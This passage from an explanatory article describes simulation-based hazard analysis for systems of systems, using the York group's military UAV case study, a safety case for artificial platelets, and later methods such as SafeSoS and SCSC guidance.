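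In the new version, engineers begin by choosing a set of vignettes, which are situations the system of systems should be able to handle. Using several gives them more chances to see normal behaviour cause an accident. They also list their safety concerns, such as collisions between aircraft, and check at each stage that the model still represents these concerns.

The engineers may start from an existing description of the system, such as one in MODAF, a UK Ministry of Defence notation. They turn this into a working simulation using an adapted version of Prometheus, a method for designing software agents. Prometheus requires them to describe how agents communicate before they design each agent in detail. A software tool can then check that every agent has the types of message it needs, but not that the agent will send them in a permitted order. The engineers must still make many decisions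 themselves, so mistakes can enter the model between the description and the finished program.

The deviations now come from the agents as well as the safety concerns. Engineers divide a generic agent into six parts and apply five guide words to each, instead of applying seven guide words to the channels between agents.

In 2006, the researchers used their probability threshold to discard rules after they had run the simulation. In the later version, the simulator calculates the probability of each combination first and skips any that fall below the threshold. With the 2006 assumptions, the military case study would have needed 988 runs for its single scenario instead of 262,144. But skipping combinations makes the assumption of independence more dangerous. If the simulator skips the one in which a jammer silences four UAVs, nobody will find out whether it leads to an accident.

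The York group also adopted a method of causal tracing by Lam and Barber to help engineers explain an accident once they have found it. A learned rule may link a loss of radio communications to a collision without showing what happened in between, and the full log of a simulation is too long to read comfortably. The group's software stores background knowledge about which types of event can cause which others. Starting from the accident, it searches the log for earlier events that could have caused it, then looks for the causes of those events in turn, until it reaches the initial state of the simulation or something that came from outside. It then draws a network of the causes.

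For example, the software might find that a UAV attacked because it had chosen a plan for an air strike. It had chosen the plan because its goal was to destroy an enemy unit, and it had formed that goal after receiving the unit's location. The artillery accident in the 2006 case study might be harder to trace, because UAV 4 contributed to it by not sending reports, and a log of events may contain no entry for a message that nobody sent. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly also warned that a convincing explanation from the software could lead engineers to overlook other ways the same hazard might arise.

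After the analysis, engineers may change the design of individual members, how members work together, or the safety policy. They can then simulate the revised system, which makes the method similar to the 2005 proposal for testing policies.

Alexander and his colleagues applied the later version to two case studies, one hypothetical and one provided by industry. In 2008 they wrote that these had produced "some interesting hazards", but did not describe them. They also wrote that it was important to repeat the work in a real industrial or operational development.

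## Judging what the analysis shows

A simulated accident happens in a computer model, and the real system of systems may behave differently. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly acknowledged this as the standard objection to their kind of work. They replied that engineers do almost all hazard analysis on a model of a system rather than the system itself. A real system is too complicated to study whole, and much of its detail is irrelevant to safety. Hazard analysis also has to start early, before the designers have settled the details.

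This reply doesn't make a simulation as trustworthy as a diagram, and the researchers admitted one important difference. People who work through a diagram by hand can use common sense to make up for its faults. They might assume, for example, that a helicopter pilot would turn away from a landing site under artillery fire, whereas a simulated pilot does so only if someone has programmed it to.

### A hypothesis to check

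The researchers therefore claimed only "weak prediction", a term they took from a RAND report on military simulation by Dewar and colleagues. An unexpected accident in a simulation gives engineers a hypothesis that they must test by other means. Hodges, who co-wrote the RAND report, had already argued in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991) that most of the central models in combat analysis could never be adequately validated but could still be used fruitfully. He added that nobody had a theory of how to interpret the results.

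An engineer could check the artillery accident in the military case study by finding out whether real gunners choose targets in the order the model assumes, and whether they know where the helicopters are. If the real procedures would allow the accident, the engineer has found a real hazard, even if other parts of the model are wrong. Otherwise, the accident is only a product of the simulation.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly considered the method useful if it finds a single hazard that other methods missed, even if some of its other findings turn out to be unrealistic. They accepted, though, that investigating too many false hazards could make the method impractical. The military case study gives some idea of the work involved. It left 81 rules above the probability threshold, and the researchers linked them to just three hazards.

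### What a clean result is worth

Finding no hazards is much weaker evidence, because the analysis may miss a hazard in the model, or the model may leave out a real hazard.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious undiscovered hazard. If the hazard exists, the model has a 50% chance of including it, and the search finds 90% of the hazards in the model. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the hazard falls only to about 35%. A perfect search of the same model would reduce it to 33%, but the original search would reduce it to 16% if the model had a 90% chance of including the hazard.

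In the military case study, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly listed collisions between two helicopters, and between a helicopter and a UAV, as possible accidents. Neither happened in any of the 262,144 combinations of failures. But UAVs that could not detect other aircraft did hit other UAVs, and they could also have hit a helicopter in their path. The helicopters may have avoided collisions only because of the routes and timings in the one scenario. The researchers concluded only that they had not identified any hazards leading to these accidents.

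Other methods can search a model more thoroughly. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022), Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues proposed exhaustively analysing a formal model to find unsafe behaviour, then examining that behaviour in detail in a simulation. This approach could still miss a hazard that is absent from the formal model. The York group chose simulation over exhaustive techniques such as model checking because simulation works with almost any kind of agent, including one controlled by a neural network.

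Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly called the completeness of an analysis their biggest concern. They thought engineers could never confirm it by observation and would need a theory of when it is reasonable to believe that an analysis is complete, but they did not offer one.

The York group also worried that engineers who see no hazards in a detailed model, especially one with attractive animation, may conclude that there are none. They did not intend their method to confirm that a system is safe, but recognised that any hazard analysis affects how safe people believe the system to be.

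Their remaining concern is that a convincing explanation may stop engineers from looking for others. This applies to the artillery accident, where the explanation and the suggested remedy both centred on UAV 4. But anything else that changed the order of events, such as a delayed take-off, might also put a helicopter under fire.

### The artificial platelets

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly's medical example involves the same difficulties. One hazard is that a platelet goes somewhere it shouldn't, for example by crossing the blood-brain barrier. Designers could make stray platelets destroy themselves, make platelets that are stable only in the chemical conditions of a blood vessel, or make them too short-lived to do harm elsewhere. All these solutions work on one platelet at a time, so the arguments for them resemble those for conventional machines.

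An oversized clot is harder to deal with. It could block a blood vessel and cause a stroke, even though each platelet might be sticking to its neighbours as intended. To prevent this, the platelets would probably have to detect that they had formed a clot where none was needed, then take it apart. That would be another emergent behaviour besides clotting, and the designers would need evidence that it worked. Doctors could scan for clots instead, but they might not have a scanner, scanning could interfere with a badly injured patient's other treatment, and they could miss a small clot in an obscure place.

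The safety target of less than one accident per million uses is hard to translate into a requirement for each platelet, because one treatment could involve billions of them. If a single faulty platelet could cause an accident, each platelet in a dose of one billion would need a failure probability below about 10⁻¹⁵. But a few faulty platelets may do no harm if the rest compensate for them, and working platelets can form a dangerous clot if there are many of them. The researchers concluded that no simple conversion was possible.

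Their safety case deals with as many hazards as possible by simple means, leaving more effort for the difficult ones. Besides the argument about membranes, they worked out part of another about platelets that don't last long enough. They define an acceptable lifespan as the average for natural platelets and rely on experiments for normal conditions. For abnormal conditions, they consider attack by the immune system and reactions with prescribed drugs. The evidence includes a theoretical claim that the platelets don't resemble anything the immune system attacks, and the absence of such attacks in clinical trials.

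The researchers' own hazard analysis suggests a weakness in that evidence. The immune system learns, so a patient might show no ill effects from a first treatment but severe ones from a second. A trial that treated each patient only once could miss this.

Trials are also too small to confirm such a strict safety target. If 3,000 treatments produced no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million treatments without an accident.

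Engineers therefore have to combine trials with theory, simulation and animal tests. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly cited work by Littlewood and Wright showing that adding a new kind of evidence does not always justify more confidence. If a theory and a simulation share a mistaken assumption, for example, their agreement means little. Kelly and his colleagues wanted a systematic way to combine confidence in different parts of an argument, but knew of no satisfactory one. One existing scheme graded each claim from 1 to 4, but nobody could say what a grade of 2 meant in practice.

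They did not work out an argument for the oversized clot because they expected it to require new techniques. Disseminated intravascular coagulation (clots throughout the body), the accident for which they had found no hazard, has an unknown root cause, though platelets are involved.

The safety case does not cover this accident because it addresses only identified hazards. The researchers wrote that a real safety case would need a separate argument that the list of hazards was complete, and that this could be very hard to make. Simulation might not help much, because engineers can't deliberately model a mechanism they don't know about. A simulation that showed no widespread clotting would therefore offer little reassurance.

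Engineers usually know more about aircraft than about platelets, but the York researchers warned against assuming that engineers know every detail of a large machine. Their example was a 1974 crash caused by a DC-10 cargo door that was hard to shut.

Developers can make the argument easier by limiting how people use the system. An artificial platelet might be too dangerous for a patient with a cardiac stent, where unwanted clots could form. The safety case could exclude these patients, provided doctors received a clear warning. Once the product is in use, its operators should compare the actual rate of accidents and incidents with the predictions. The researchers considered such evidence far more reliable than models or earlier tests, and thought developers should reassess the system if the evidence did not match the safety case.

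### Whether systems of systems need their own methods

In 2011, Rae and Alexander asked whether the concept of a system of systems helps engineers find hazards. They thought critics were right to question the distinction between systems of systems and large integrated systems. These critics argued that all safety analysis should consider people and organisations as well as machines, and that systems of systems don't need separate methods.

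Rae and Alexander nevertheless identified circumstances in which existing techniques, even those designed to take account of people and organisations, are unreliable at finding certain types of hazard. These circumstances cover only some of what people usually call systems of systems. They thought that recognising these circumstances would help organisations with several interacting equipment programmes, but that applying new techniques broadly, without knowing where they work best, would be counterproductive. They recommended cautious investment and careful measurement of costs and benefits.

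The military case study fits this narrower view. The danger of a UAV that can't detect other aircraft is obvious, and an analyst with a list of guide words would probably find it without a simulation. The artillery accident makes a better case for simulation. An analyst might consider what happens if UAV 4 loses its communications, but would struggle to work out on paper that the guns would then fire on a helicopter, or that a second communications failure would save the helicopter.

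The case study does not measure the benefit of simulation. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly checked the learned rules against their own study of the simulation runs, but did not compare their results with those of analysts working without a simulation. The later standard of finding one new hazard is also incomplete by Rae and Alexander's criteria, because it leaves out the cost of finding that hazard.

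### Later methods and guidance

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have studied a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock between crushers, working alongside a wheel loader and an excavator. Baumgart and colleagues proposed HISoS, a structured process for finding hazards in systems of systems, and used quarry automation as their example. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, combines guide words with fault trees. Some of the guide words cover messages that arrive late, contain too little information or go to the wrong machine.

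| Deviation | Possible causes | Possible consequences | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hauler receives the position of the loader or crusher late | Interference with the communication link, or loss of the GPS signal | The hauler gets too close to another machine | Install roadside communication devices |
| The hauler receives only part of its mission | Intermittent communication | The hauler can't complete its mission, or enters an area where people are working | Add wireless access points and resend the message |
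| The wrong hauler receives a mission | A person gives the wrong command and the management system fails to detect it | Injury or death, or damage to a machine | Use an efficient networking protocol |

The last recommendation does not address the cause, since an efficient network would still deliver a mistaken command. A reviewer has to check both that the table is complete and that each remedy would work.

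A fault tree begins with an accident and works back through its possible causes. It can include several failures that must happen together, and engineers can use it to calculate the accident's probability. But they have to think of the combinations themselves, whereas the York simulator tries them automatically. Ul Muram and colleagues also use "emergent behaviour" more broadly than the York group, to include planned exchanges between machines, such as a loader calling a hauler. A guide-word analysis of such exchanges needs no simulation, but it starts from deviations and so is poorly suited to finding accidents in which every machine behaves normally.

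Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat also wrote *Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance for the University of York's programme on the safety of autonomous systems. It describes a process called SafeSoS, which organises information at three levels. The macro level covers the boundary of the system of systems, its environment and typical scenarios. The meso level covers the interactions between members, and the micro level covers each member separately. Analysts then apply guide words to this information.

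SafeSoS makes clear who should supply each kind of information, and it includes changes in membership in the analysis. For example, the guide word "more" can prompt analysts to consider an increase in the number of machines. In the quarry, an operator with a handheld remote control can add a hauler during production. But the process has no equivalent of the York simulator, so analysts must work out themselves how such a change would affect the other machines.

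In the University of York's guidance *Using simulation*, engineers first carry out a safety analysis, and the situations it identifies determine what the simulation must cover. This keeps the model focused on known dangers but makes it less likely to reveal new ones. The difference from the earlier York method is one of degree. Alexander and his colleagues also listed the types of accident in advance, but they then used simulation to search for unknown ways those accidents could happen.

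The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an association for people who work in system safety, makes a broader case for new methods than Rae and Alexander did. In its *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), the club says that traditional tools cannot adequately analyse today's complex systems, partly because of emergent behaviour. The guidance describes techniques that can replace or supplement those tools throughout a system's life.

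The club's Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG) notes on its web page that new complex systems also arise when people combine existing systems and services and then rely on them for safety. The group's background reading includes *Safer Complex Systems*, a framework that McDermid, Burton and colleagues wrote at the University of York.

The working group has tried its guidance on possible projects. Hobbs and Parsons (2025) report in *Complex Systems Guidance* that surprises during this work led to changes in the guidance. The group was still revising it in June 2026, when it discussed a draft of version 2.3.
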